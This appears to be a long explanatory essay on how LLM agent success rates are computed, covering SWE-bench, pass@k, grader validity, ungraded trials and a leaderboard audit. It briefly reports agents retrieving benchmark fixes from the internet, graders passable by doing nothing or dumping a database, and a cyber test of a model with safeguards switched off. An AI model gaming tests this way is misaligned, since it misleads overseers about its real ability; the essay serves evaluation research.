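# Measuring the task success rate of LLM agents: how pass rates are computed and what they do and do not capture

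## What a success rate is and how an evaluation suite produces it

An AI agent's task success rate is the share of its attempts at a set of test tasks that a grader marks as successful. Developers publish these rates when they release a model, researchers use them to argue that a new method works, and companies consult them before choosing which system to deploy. The rate is easy to calculate, and most of the difficulty is in deciding beforehand what the agent consists of, what the tasks are and what counts as success.

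### The parts of an evaluation

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To act, it needs a program around it, called a scaffold (some developers say harness). The scaffold supplies the prompts and the tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database. It also carries out the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and decides when to stop. An agent is the model and the scaffold together, and a success rate always measures both. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on 300 programming tasks with two scaffolds. The model solved 11% of the tasks with a plain Linux command line and 18% with a set of search, viewing and editing commands designed for language models.

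A task is a single test with defined inputs and a success criterion. Each task has an environment, which consists of the files, programs, databases or websites the agent acts on, and every attempt should begin from the same starting state. A suite is a fixed collection of tasks, and a published suite is commonly called a benchmark. A trial is one attempt by an agent at one task, and its trajectory is the recorded sequence of messages, actions and results. After the trial, a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, marks it as a pass or fail.

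Whether an agent passes a task usually depends on the state in which it leaves the environment, and its own account of its work may not count. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say at the end that it booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### One task, from issue text to verdict

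Much of the current practice took shape on *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a suite of 2,294 tasks drawn from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each task is based on an issue that a user reported and a developer then fixed. The agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the project from before the fix. It does not see the developer's fix, which serves as the reference solution, or the tests that the developer added.

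Those tests fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, so they check whether the reported problem is gone. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether a repair breaks something else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

One of the tasks comes from requests, a library that Python programs use to fetch web pages. A user had noticed that if a program supplied the request method as bytes, written `b'GET'` in Python, the library turned it into text that still included the letter b and the quotation marks. The server answered this malformed method with a "404 Not Found" error. The issue text identified the line that caused the bug, `method = builtin_str(method)`.

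Yang and colleagues print their agent's whole trajectory on this task, which took ten commands. The agent searched for the file named in the issue, found two matches, and opened the one that was not in a build directory. The scaffold's file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time and the relevant line was not among them, so the agent searched within the file and jumped to it at line 428. It inserted three lines containing a comment and a check that decodes the method to ordinary text if it arrives as bytes. It then created a small script that sent a request with a bytes method, ran it, received status code 200 (success), deleted the script and submitted its work. The scaffold saved the changes as a patch, a file that lists the lines added and removed.

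In the procedure of Jimenez and colleagues, a grading program restores a clean snapshot of the project, installs it, adds the developer's tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair its format, the trial fails. A test missing from the results counts as failed. The trial passes only if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passes, and there is no partial credit.

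The patch for requests passed. The developer had solved the problem differently, by calling a helper function already in the library, but the grader does not compare the wording of the two solutions. In a task from the documentation generator Sphinx, a model edited the correct function but made it behave as though a certain setting were always on. That patch failed because one of the tests ran with the setting off.

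### The formula

Suppose that a suite has n tasks, that the agent makes m₁ trials of task 1 and passes c₁ of them, and so on up to task n. The success rate is then

success rate = (c₁/m₁ + c₂/m₂ + … + cₙ/mₙ) / n

The success rate is the fraction of trials passed on each task, averaged over tasks. With one trial per task, this is the number of tasks passed divided by the number attempted. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo passed 286 of the 2,294 tasks, or 12.47%.

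If every task has the same number of trials, dividing total passes by total trials gives the same success rate as averaging over tasks. Otherwise, the two results can differ. For example, an agent that passes all eight trials of one task and fails both trials of another has passed 80% of its trials, but its success rate by the formula is 50%, because averaging over tasks gives each task the same weight regardless of how many times the agent attempted it.

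The usual name for this score, pass@1, comes from work on code-writing models that predates LLM agents. Researchers used to test those models mostly by comparing their programs with a reference text, which penalised correct programs that looked different. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems, and counted a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of its behaviour. The paper scored models by pass@k, a measure adopted from Kulal and colleagues (2019). Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over problems, so pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt.

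In 2023, SWE-bench extended this kind of grading from short functions to whole projects. Its first scores came from models working without an agent, which received the issue and some automatically retrieved files and had to write the patch in a single attempt. The best of them, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. A year later, Yang and colleagues tested an agent on the same tasks and reported "% Resolved or pass@1" as a single measure. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) observe in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most papers on agents still base their scores on a single run of each task.

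Evaluation suites become outdated faster than the formula for the success rate. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) describes how OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks vetted by professional developers, because some of the original tasks had vague issues or misleading tests. By June 2026, the highest score on SWE-bench Verified was 95.5%, according to a table compiled by R&D World (2026). A score that high leaves little room to tell strong agents apart.

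In late 2026, developers report results on newer suites. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores between 49.1% and 74.6% for that model on FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 (programming), AutomationBench (business workflows) and Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research). In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, two Google engineers, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), name Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE as common choices for coding agents. Most suites cover only one field. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) try to address this in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* with 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology.

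### Why a task has a success probability

A multiple-choice test compares a model's single answer with a key, but an agent works for much longer on a task. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, note that a single trial often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and that agents can get trapped in loops or fail catastrophically in ways that plain text generation cannot. Each action also changes the environment for the next one, so an agent has to deal with the effects of its earlier mistakes. In the SWE-agent trajectories, an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. Some of that drop is probably a selection effect, since difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time, but repeated failed edits were also a common way for whole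 trials to fail.

The same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on another, because models normally choose each token partly at random and tools may respond differently each time. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two trials of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and that this small difference then grows into a different strategy.

The average score can stay almost the same from run to run even when different tasks pass. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and every run scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, or 52 to 56 tasks. Across the six runs, 98 different tasks passed at least once. At most 52 of them can have passed every time, so at least 46 passed in one run and failed in another.

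It is natural to describe such a task by the probability that the agent passes it. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define this probability as the expected value of the verdict, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, over all the trajectories the agent might produce on the task. For a fixed agent and grader, the probability is fixed but not known exactly. Repeated trials give the estimate c/m, where c is the number of passes and m is the number of trials. A different agent would have a different probability on the same task, as would the same agent under a stricter grader, so a task has no difficulty independent of the agent and grader.

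The success rate on a suite estimates the agent's probability of solving a task, averaged over the suite's tasks. An average of 50% could come from an agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, or from one that has a 50% chance of solving each task. Estimators that use repeated trials of each task, such as pass@k with k greater than 1, can distinguish these two agents.

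### Three questions that share one number

People use the same success rate to judge how well an agent does on the tasks tested, how well it would do on other tasks of the same kind, and how well it will do in actual use. Each judgment needs different evidence.

If a success rate is meant to describe performance only on the suite's own tasks, its only statistical uncertainty comes from the limited number of trials. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more independent trials can make this uncertainty as small as one likes. Measuring performance on those tasks is enough for a developer checking whether a recent change to the scaffold has broken something that used to work.

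An evaluation suite is only a sample of the tasks of its kind. Even knowing the agent's exact success probability on every task in the suite would not tell us how it performs on tasks outside it, and running more trials would not help. The success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on one task and 0.8 on another, and the first task occurs three times as often as the second. The agent's success rate over that population is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%. A suite that contained each task once would give 50%, even if both probabilities were measured exactly.

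Real suites are far from random samples of tasks. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 proposed code changes and kept the 2,294 that had been accepted, were linked to an issue, added new tests, and came from a project that still installed and ran. The suite therefore leaves out faults that nobody fixed and faults that were fixed without a new test.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which built a suite from fresh GitHub issues of the same type as those in SWE-bench, shows how large the gap to other tasks can be. An approach that resolved 43.20% of SWE-bench tasks resolved only 19.25% of the new ones under identical settings. The rate was 22.96% on new issues from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% on issues from other projects, although the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. Harder issues could explain part of the overall drop, but greater difficulty probably doesn't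 explain the difference between the two groups of projects. Familiarity with the projects in SWE-bench is a more likely reason for that difference.

Performance in use is even harder to infer from a suite's success rate. Real users phrase requests loosely, the agent may have different tools and permissions than it had in the test, and there is usually no hidden set of tests to check the result. According to Milletarì and Kundu, how far benchmark results apply to production depends on how closely the benchmark reflects deployment conditions. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence if they don't match real patterns of use, and recommends testing an agent that works in roughly the same way as the one in production. No formula converts a suite's success rate into a success rate in use, so a claim about the latter needs separate evidence of how closely the suite matches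 real use.

### Outcome validity and task validity

Using a success rate to measure an ability assumes that an agent that passes a task has that ability. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits this assumption into two conditions. Outcome validity holds when an agent passes if and only if it accomplished the task. Task validity holds when an agent can accomplish the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. If both conditions hold, a pass shows that the agent accomplished the task and therefore has the ability.

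Each condition can fail in two ways. When a suite lacks outcome validity, its grader produces false passes or false fails. The tests in SWE-bench Verified can miss unusual cases, so a patch may pass them and still be wrong. Anthropic found the opposite error in CORE-Bench, a suite in which agents reproduce the results of research papers. The expected answer was 96.124991…, and the grader penalised 96.12.

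A task validity problem is a fault in the task or its environment, so even a perfectly accurate grader would not fix it. Some tasks become impossible for a capable agent. In WebArena, a suite of browser tasks, the simulated websites limited how many requests a visitor could make, which stopped agents from finishing. Other tasks can be passed by an agent that lacks the ability being tested. In τ-bench, a suite of customer-service conversations, some airline customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and decline. An agent that does nothing leaves the bookings in the same state as one that declines for the right reason. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

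## Fixing the conditions of the test and counting every trial

Even when the tasks are sound and the grader is accurate, a success rate depends on the conditions under which the agent ran. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, gives an extreme example. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in all 12 of its trials, a 100% success rate.

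The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and notes that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access. Each of these conditions could have raised the success rate, because the public version might refuse to attack at all, defenders might shut out an intruder they noticed, and an attacker without the extra access would have more to do. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, the AI Security Institute adds that its test networks do not penalize agents for setting off alerts.

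Switching off the safeguards makes sense for measuring what the model could do for someone who got around them. The test also shows a real difference between models, since OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every trial. But the 100% success rate does not estimate how often GPT-6.2 Astra would break into a real company's systems.

### Model version, reasoning effort and scaffold

A model's name does not fully identify it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) behind the same address without notice. Services that resell access to many models could also supply versions compressed to different degrees under one name. An evaluator who wants to repeat a measurement should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, and always record the provider and the date. Testing the current version makes sense only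 if the aim is to describe what users get that week.

Kapoor and colleagues ran into these problems while building the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs every agent through one shared program and records its trajectories, token use and cost. They ran 21,730 trials with nine models on nine suites, covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, for about $40,000. The design varies the model, the scaffold and the suite separately. Earlier results seldom allowed such comparisons, since only two of the nine suites had results for four or more of these models with the same scaffold.

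They also varied reasoning effort, which controls how much text a model generates for itself before it acts. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The models were from 2025, and the high setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result may not hold for newer models with larger allowances. Still, an evaluator can't assume the highest setting will give the highest score. Anyone who wants to know the most a model can do should try several settings, while a company choosing a product should test the one it would pay for.

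Evaluators usually either give every model the same scaffold or give each model the one its developer recommends. A common scaffold keeps differences in tools and prompts out of the comparison, while a recommended one is closer to what customers use and less likely to limit the model's performance. Scaffolds written for a specific benchmark also tend to outperform general-purpose ones. They did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

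Even when every model uses the same scaffold, the choice of scaffold affects the results. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with each of four general-purpose scaffolds on up to six suites, running each task four times. On 45 SWE-bench tasks, the model MiniMax M3 succeeded in 30.6% of trials with the scaffold Codex CLI and 62.8% with OpenCode. On LOCA-Bench, a suite of long planning tasks, it scored 87.0 with Codex CLI and 24.0 or less with the other scaffolds. The choice can also change which model scores higher. On the SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax by 36.1% to 30.6% when both used Codex CLI, but lost by 32.2% to 62.8% when both used OpenCode.

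To find the source of failures, Zhang and colleagues also measured the valid completion rate, which is the share of trials that ended normally and left the grader something to evaluate, whether right or wrong. A low rate suggests timeouts, badly formed commands or poor recovery from errors. A high rate with a low score suggests a failure of the model, but does not prove it. On ClawMark, a suite of multi-day workflows, Kimi K2.7 had a valid completion rate of 100% in Codex CLI and scored 12.0 out of 100. In OpenCode, its rate was 88% and it scored 70.4. Because the same model scored so much higher in OpenCode, its failures in Codex CLI cannot be blamed on the model alone.

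### Limits on time, tokens and memory

Agents can get stuck in loops, so every trial needs a limit on steps, tokens, money or time. A tight limit saves money and rewards efficient agents, which matters to anyone who has to wait for the result. A generous limit helps separate tasks the agent cannot do from tasks it does slowly.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how time limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a suite of command-line tasks. At the standard limits, more than half of the failed trials had run out of time. The share was 68% for agents using the scaffold Claude Code and 18% for those using Gemini CLI. GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the suite's own basic scaffold, but most of that gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points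 to 5. Codex's advantage was therefore mostly speed. Some small open models levelled off well short of solving every task as their time limits increased.

When a limit was too tight, their rule is to allow at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader need. They also recommend testing how sensitive the results are to the limit. An evaluator on a small budget could rerun a subset of the tasks with a much longer limit to see whether the standard one determines the result of the comparison.

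How much an agent can do within a limit on clock time also depends on the speed of the provider's servers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in 2026, mentions that pass rates seemed to fluctuate with the time of day, probably because response times vary with traffic, though the company had not measured the effect. A token limit avoids this problem, but it does not penalise an agent for starting a program that runs for an hour.

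Anthropic measured the effect of memory and processing power on Terminal-Bench 2.0 results. The benchmark recommends an amount of each for every task. The company's system had guaranteed each trial the recommended amount but killed any trial that exceeded it, so a brief spike in memory use could end a trial that was going well. Engineers then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six configurations, ranging from this strict limit to no limit.

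The share of trials lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict configuration to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no cap. Raising resources to three times the recommended level barely changed the success rate, because most of the trials that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose faster than the errors fell, and with no cap it was 6 percentage points higher than under the strict configuration. The extra memory let the agent use methods that would otherwise have been impossible. On one statistics task, some models first installed a large set of data-analysis packages, which exhausted a tight memory limit before they had written any of the solution, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory.

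Anthropic recommends specifying a guaranteed amount of resources and a separate, higher limit, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic still advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

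The software on the machine also affects the score. Buchanan and colleagues describe how the Chinese developer Z.ai raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.4% to 57.9% by repairing only the environments. One repair installed a standard utility because the agent had been crashing without it.

### Simulated users and network access

Customer-service tasks need a simulated customer. A fixed script behaves identically in every trial but can't answer questions its author didn't foresee. A language model can answer them, but it makes mistakes, and changing the model or its prompt changes the test. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) excludes a trial for a wrong answer from the simulated user only if that answer could have affected a criterion the agent failed. This rule protects agents from unfair failures, but it keeps trials that the agent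 passed with the help of a wrong answer, so the exclusions can only raise the success rate.

Network access presents a similar conflict between realism and control. Developers look things up and install packages, and many tasks require this. But when tasks come from public projects, the solutions are often online too. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, tested two models on SWE-bench Pro before and after restricting internet access and sealing the project's version history, which can contain the fix. Claude Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor audited trajectories and found that agents had often retrieved the fix. This probably explains much of the drop, though some of it could come from losing access to legitimate documentation.

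Open internet access also makes a test harder to repeat. Buchanan and colleagues found that 12 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had changed after release because they relied on packages, online services or web pages that changed. An evaluator can partly avoid both problems by storing fixed copies of the packages that the tasks need and blocking everything else, but this makes the test less realistic.

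### Which trials count

The evaluator must decide which trials to count in the denominator. Suppose an agent attempts each of the 100 tasks in a suite once. Forty trials pass, 40 fail and 20 never reach the grader. If the ungraded trials count as failures, the success rate is 40/100, or 40%. If the evaluator drops them, it is 40/80, or 50%. Any number of those 20 might have passed, so the rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

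If P of N trials pass and U are ungraded, the pass rate lies between P/N and (P + U)/N. Dropping the ungraded trials gives the right answer only if they would have passed as often as the graded ones. That is often doubtful, because connections are more likely to fail and agents are more likely to run out of memory during long, difficult tasks.

Such gaps are common in published results. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. Depending on how the 23 missing tasks would have gone, a model's pass rate on the full set could vary by 4.6 percentage points. In the Zero Energy test, the AI Security Institute stated that GPT-6 Astra, the other successful model, had solved the network in "every completed run". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes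 All 12 Tests* (2026), the model completed 11 trials before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Its success rate is 100% if only completed trials count, or 92% if the interrupted one counts as a failure.

The choice can matter much more when trials often end badly. On AgentSkillOS, a suite scored from 0 to 100, MiniMax M3 in Codex CLI averaged about 95 on the trials that ended properly, but only 36 over all trials, because little more than a third ended properly. Zhang and colleagues keep every scheduled trial in the denominator.

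Dropping trials can also change a comparison between agents. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) compared published results for two scaffolds, Agentless and SWE-agent, both running GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent had submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless for 4. Agentless led by 15.6 points when missing patches counted as failures and by 13.3 when they were left out. The paper also examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models. None reported the number of failed or skipped trials next to the score, and most dropped them without a visible count.

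The remedy is to write down, before seeing any results, how each kind of incomplete trial will count. The main principle is to replace trials that fail because of the test equipment and keep those that fail because of the agent in the denominator. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a suite of tasks on making programs run faster, applies this to 768 scored trials. Another 345 ended without a score because of failed calls to the model, cancellations or other interruptions, and each was replaced by a continuation or a new trial. Wrong output, timeouts and running out of memory counted as failures.

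It is not always clear whether the agent or the environment caused a failure. Anthropic's strict configuration turned brief memory spikes into crashes, which it would be unfair to blame on the agent. Running out of memory is the agent's failure only if the limit was known beforehand and left reasonable room. A fault in the environment also doesn't prove that the agent would otherwise have passed. On three suites of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, agents met at least one barrier, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed, but they might well have failed many of those tasks anyway.

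Failed calls to the model are easy to mistake for the agent's behaviour. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), agents run companies in a simulated supply chain. When a call failed, the program recorded an order of zero and a broken rule, as though the agent had decided to order nothing. One model's calls failed because it exceeded a limit of 20 requests per minute. Some of another model's calls failed because it used its entire allowance of 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. A new trial is appropriate in the first case, but the second is a failure of the agent under the chosen token limit. *MANGO Arena* recommends reporting separately how often an agent never made a decision.

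A grader can examine the state an agent left when it timed out instead of automatically failing the trial. In the data of Buchanan and colleagues, 11.8% of timed-out trials passed, but about 27% of trials had already been removed as infrastructure failures.

Refusals should normally count as failures because they leave the user's task undone, and their number should be reported separately. *AOS-Bench* (2026) left 36 of 1,345 trials unscored because they had stopped before grading. Problems in the test software stopped 34 of them, and Claude Opus 5 refused to continue in the other two. Excluding two refusals has little effect on that benchmark's results, but on a suite of security tasks the same rule could remove most of a cautious model's failures from the count.

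The rule for reruns should not depend on the score. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task and the evaluator reruns every failure once, keeping the better result, the apparent pass rate becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. *Accelerate Bench* counted the three most recent eligible trials for each task, whatever their scores. A new trial should also use the same settings and a fresh environment.

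When some trials remain unscored, a fair comparison needs to use the same tasks for every scaffold. *EvoX* (2026) compares scaffolds only on tasks where all of them have scored results. This prevents a scaffold from scoring higher because its trials on the hardest tasks crashed, but the shared tasks may be easier than the full suite.

### An audit of two leaderboards

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, showed that ungraded trials can change leaderboard rankings when nobody notices them. Liu audited two leaderboards using only published records. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which was meant to make evaluation more reliable.

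The leaderboard had tested nine models on the airline tasks of τ-bench with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, written for that suite, and the general-purpose Generalist. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling, so using a general scaffold appeared to lower scores substantially.

The difference came from how conversations ended. In τ-bench, the grader runs only when the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist usually sent a closing message and exited. The customer often did not reply with the signal, so the grader never ran and the system recorded a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's trials but only 51% of Generalist's.

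Liu replayed the ungraded trials and applied the suite's grading rule. Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the 13-point gap became a tie. Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points. Neither simple treatment of missing trials is safe. Counting them as failures had given 30%, which was 13 points too low, and dropping them would have given about 59% (0.30/0.51), which is 16 points too high.

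Most of the gain came from tasks in which the agent only had to look something up, and the grader passes these whenever the database is unchanged. With the correction, Generalist is therefore graded as leniently as Tool-Calling already was. On tasks that required a change to the database, accuracy rose less, from 0.28 to 0.33, but the evidence of real success is stronger because the agent itself had made the required change in all 23 newly passed trials.

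Liu found two other errors in the same leaderboard. The software that logged model calls often recorded a call twice, once for an outer program and once for the inner one that made the call, and the cost column added both. The reported cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Because the error affected some agents and not others, it distorted comparisons of accuracy against cost.

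The second error was that the trajectories included the grader's actions. To work out the correct final state, the τ-bench grader runs the reference solution in the same environment the agent used, and the environment added these actions to the agent's list. They appeared in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, yet the list showed the complete reference solution. Anyone studying these records or training on them would be learning partly from the grader's actions.

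The other leaderboard belongs to τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, which lets users grade saved trajectories again when the grading code changes. Liu found that this can change the results considerably:

- For the banking tasks, the maintainers had announced a correction and warned that old and new scores were not comparable. It still moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- For the airline tasks, new criteria changed 77 of 800 verdicts, some in each direction, and reversed the order of two models. The release notes listed the changes but gave no warning about comparability.
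- For the telecom tasks, the program failed to recognise the type of agent in four files and rebuilt their environments without some of the necessary tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program printed them with warnings about individual calls but no error.

Liu reported the three errors in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notices to the site. The notices describe the Generalist scores as a lower bound, warn that some costs are too high and tell users to remove the reference actions from the trajectories. In early November the scores, costs and archived records were unchanged, and a proposed fix for the telecom problem was still waiting for approval.

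An audit of two leaderboards cannot show how common such errors are. Liu expects more of them because many suites grade only when a conversation ends, and many systems log the same call at several levels. Each error also produced a believable score, so no one could have detected it from the score alone.

Liu's most useful proposed check is to print, beside every score, the share of trials that were graded. With "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%", readers would have known that the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Costs should count each call once and be shown with the ratio between the raw and corrected totals, so that a doubling is easy to see. Each recorded action should be labeled as coming from the agent, the simulated user or the grader. Every score should name the version of the grader and tasks used, and anyone who regrades old trajectories should publish which verdicts changed.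 Liu also suggests putting a list of known errors inside the downloadable archive, because a notice on a website will not reach someone who already has the files.

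## How a single trial is judged a success or a failure

When a finished trial reaches the grader, the grader may run tests, compare a database with the expected one, search the agent's answer for a piece of text, or leave the decision to a language model or a person. Each method covers only part of what the agent did, and the grading errors it produces depend largely on the part it misses.

### Software tests

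Jimenez and colleagues sorted SWE-bench's tests into fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass by running them on each project before and after the developer's fix. Tests that still failed after the fix do not affect whether a trial is judged a success.

The two runs also filtered out bad tasks. A task was dropped if no test changed from fail to pass, because there was nothing to grade. It was also dropped if the first run produced certain errors about missing names, because these can mean that the tests use a name the developer invented in the fix, which an agent could hardly guess.

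The grader only runs the repaired program, so it doesn't check how the program handles untested inputs or whether the code is readable. Thin tests therefore produce false passes, while tests that depend on a detail missing from the issue produce false fails. Tests are easy to run but take a lot of work to prepare. Jimenez and colleagues, for example, built a working environment by hand for each release version of each project.

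Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for people who build suites, with questions for each kind of grader. For tests, they ask whether someone has verified the test cases and measured their quality, for example by the share of the code the tests execute. Tests of a whole workflow should cover all its branches and give the same result every time.

Some graders use fuzz testing, which runs the agent's program and a reference program on random inputs and compares their outputs. The inputs should include edge cases and a full range of values, data types and memory layouts. They must also be able to reveal mistakes. For example, the ReLU function returns zero for every negative number, so negative inputs alone cannot distinguish it from a program that always returns zero. KernelBench, a suite of tasks on writing code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its inputs but not their shape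 or memory layout, so code that would have failed on other shapes could pass.

### End states

Many tasks leave a record in a database or file system, which the grader can compare with the record a successful agent would leave. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Mei Davis, a customer played by a language model. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more, but she also wants to know both amounts. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent should return the bottle for $54.04 and leave the other items alone.

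When the conversation ends, the grader calculates

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the one the reference solution produces, where the solution is a single return refunded to Mei's credit card. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64". Each factor is otherwise 0, so a trial with the right database but a missing amount fails.

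This lets the agent phrase its questions as it likes and look up whatever it needs, since neither changes the database. It also means the grader misses some rule violations. The agent is supposed to get the customer's explicit confirmation before making a return, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent that skipped this step could still pass.

The comparison is fair only if exactly one final database is correct. If Mei's instructions did not specify how she wanted to be refunded, two good agents could leave different records. Yao and colleagues therefore tried each draft task with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, rewrote whatever was ambiguous and tried again. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates. Most of the work is in writing the tasks, and judging each trial afterwards takes almost none. The check still fails an acceptable outcome that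 the task writer did not foresee, even if it is better than the reference, and passes an agent whose misconduct leaves no trace in the database.

OSWorld, a suite in which agents operate a desktop computer, judges trials with scripts that, according to Anthropic, inspect files, application settings, database contents and parts of the user interface. Many of the scripts for its Chrome tasks locate information by its position in a web page's code. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, so an agent could do what one of those tasks asked and still be marked as failing.

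Zhu and colleagues recommend that graders of this kind accept every state a successful agent could produce. They also recommend checking things that should have stayed the same, to catch an agent that completes the task but deletes an unrelated file. The required state should also be complex enough that a trivial change can't produce it.

### Matching an answer

If the task is to find something out, the grader can compare the agent's answer with the correct text. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) has 206 office tasks built around an artificial mailbox. In one, the agent must work out what percentage of each person's emails are unread and list only the people above 50%, in descending order.

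Two string checks apply to this answer. The task's author wrote the first as a pattern meant to match any percentage, but the program searched for the pattern's literal characters. An answer containing "100.0%" therefore failed, as would any sensible answer. The second check requires the letters "lay", for the sender Kenneth Lay, so the word "delay" would satisfy it. In the recorded trial, a separate check found that the agent had analysed the senders incorrectly, so the agent deserved to fail anyway, and anyone looking only at the verdict would have had no reason to suspect that the first check was faulty.

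Matching the whole answer tends to cause false fails, because a correct answer may use different words or add a harmless sentence. Zhu and colleagues ask whether the grader allows for both variations. Searching for the correct text within a longer answer is more lenient and tends to cause false passes. For this method, Zhu and colleagues also ask whether the grader handles words such as "not", whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer, and whether the answer is complex enough to rule out guessing. In a few τ-bench tasks, an agent could pass by printing the entire database.

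Both kinds of matching take very little compute, but neither shows how the agent found the answer. Stating the required format in the task prevents many correct answers from being marked as failures. An agent that then ignores the format has made a mistake.

### A language model as judge

Code can't easily check whether a summary leaves out something important or whether a long job was finished properly. An evaluator can instead have a language model judge the agent's work against a rubric, a written description of what to look for.

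Another EmailBench task asks the agent to create three folders and sort an inbox. It must first move messages from automated senders, then those of high importance, then the remaining unread ones, without moving sent mail. The order matters because some automated messages are also marked as important. Six coded checks confirm that the folders exist, that the agent moved at least four automated messages and at least four important ones, and that it did not move sent mail. They do not check which folder the messages went to. The rubric covers the order of the steps and requires a report of how many messages went into each folder.

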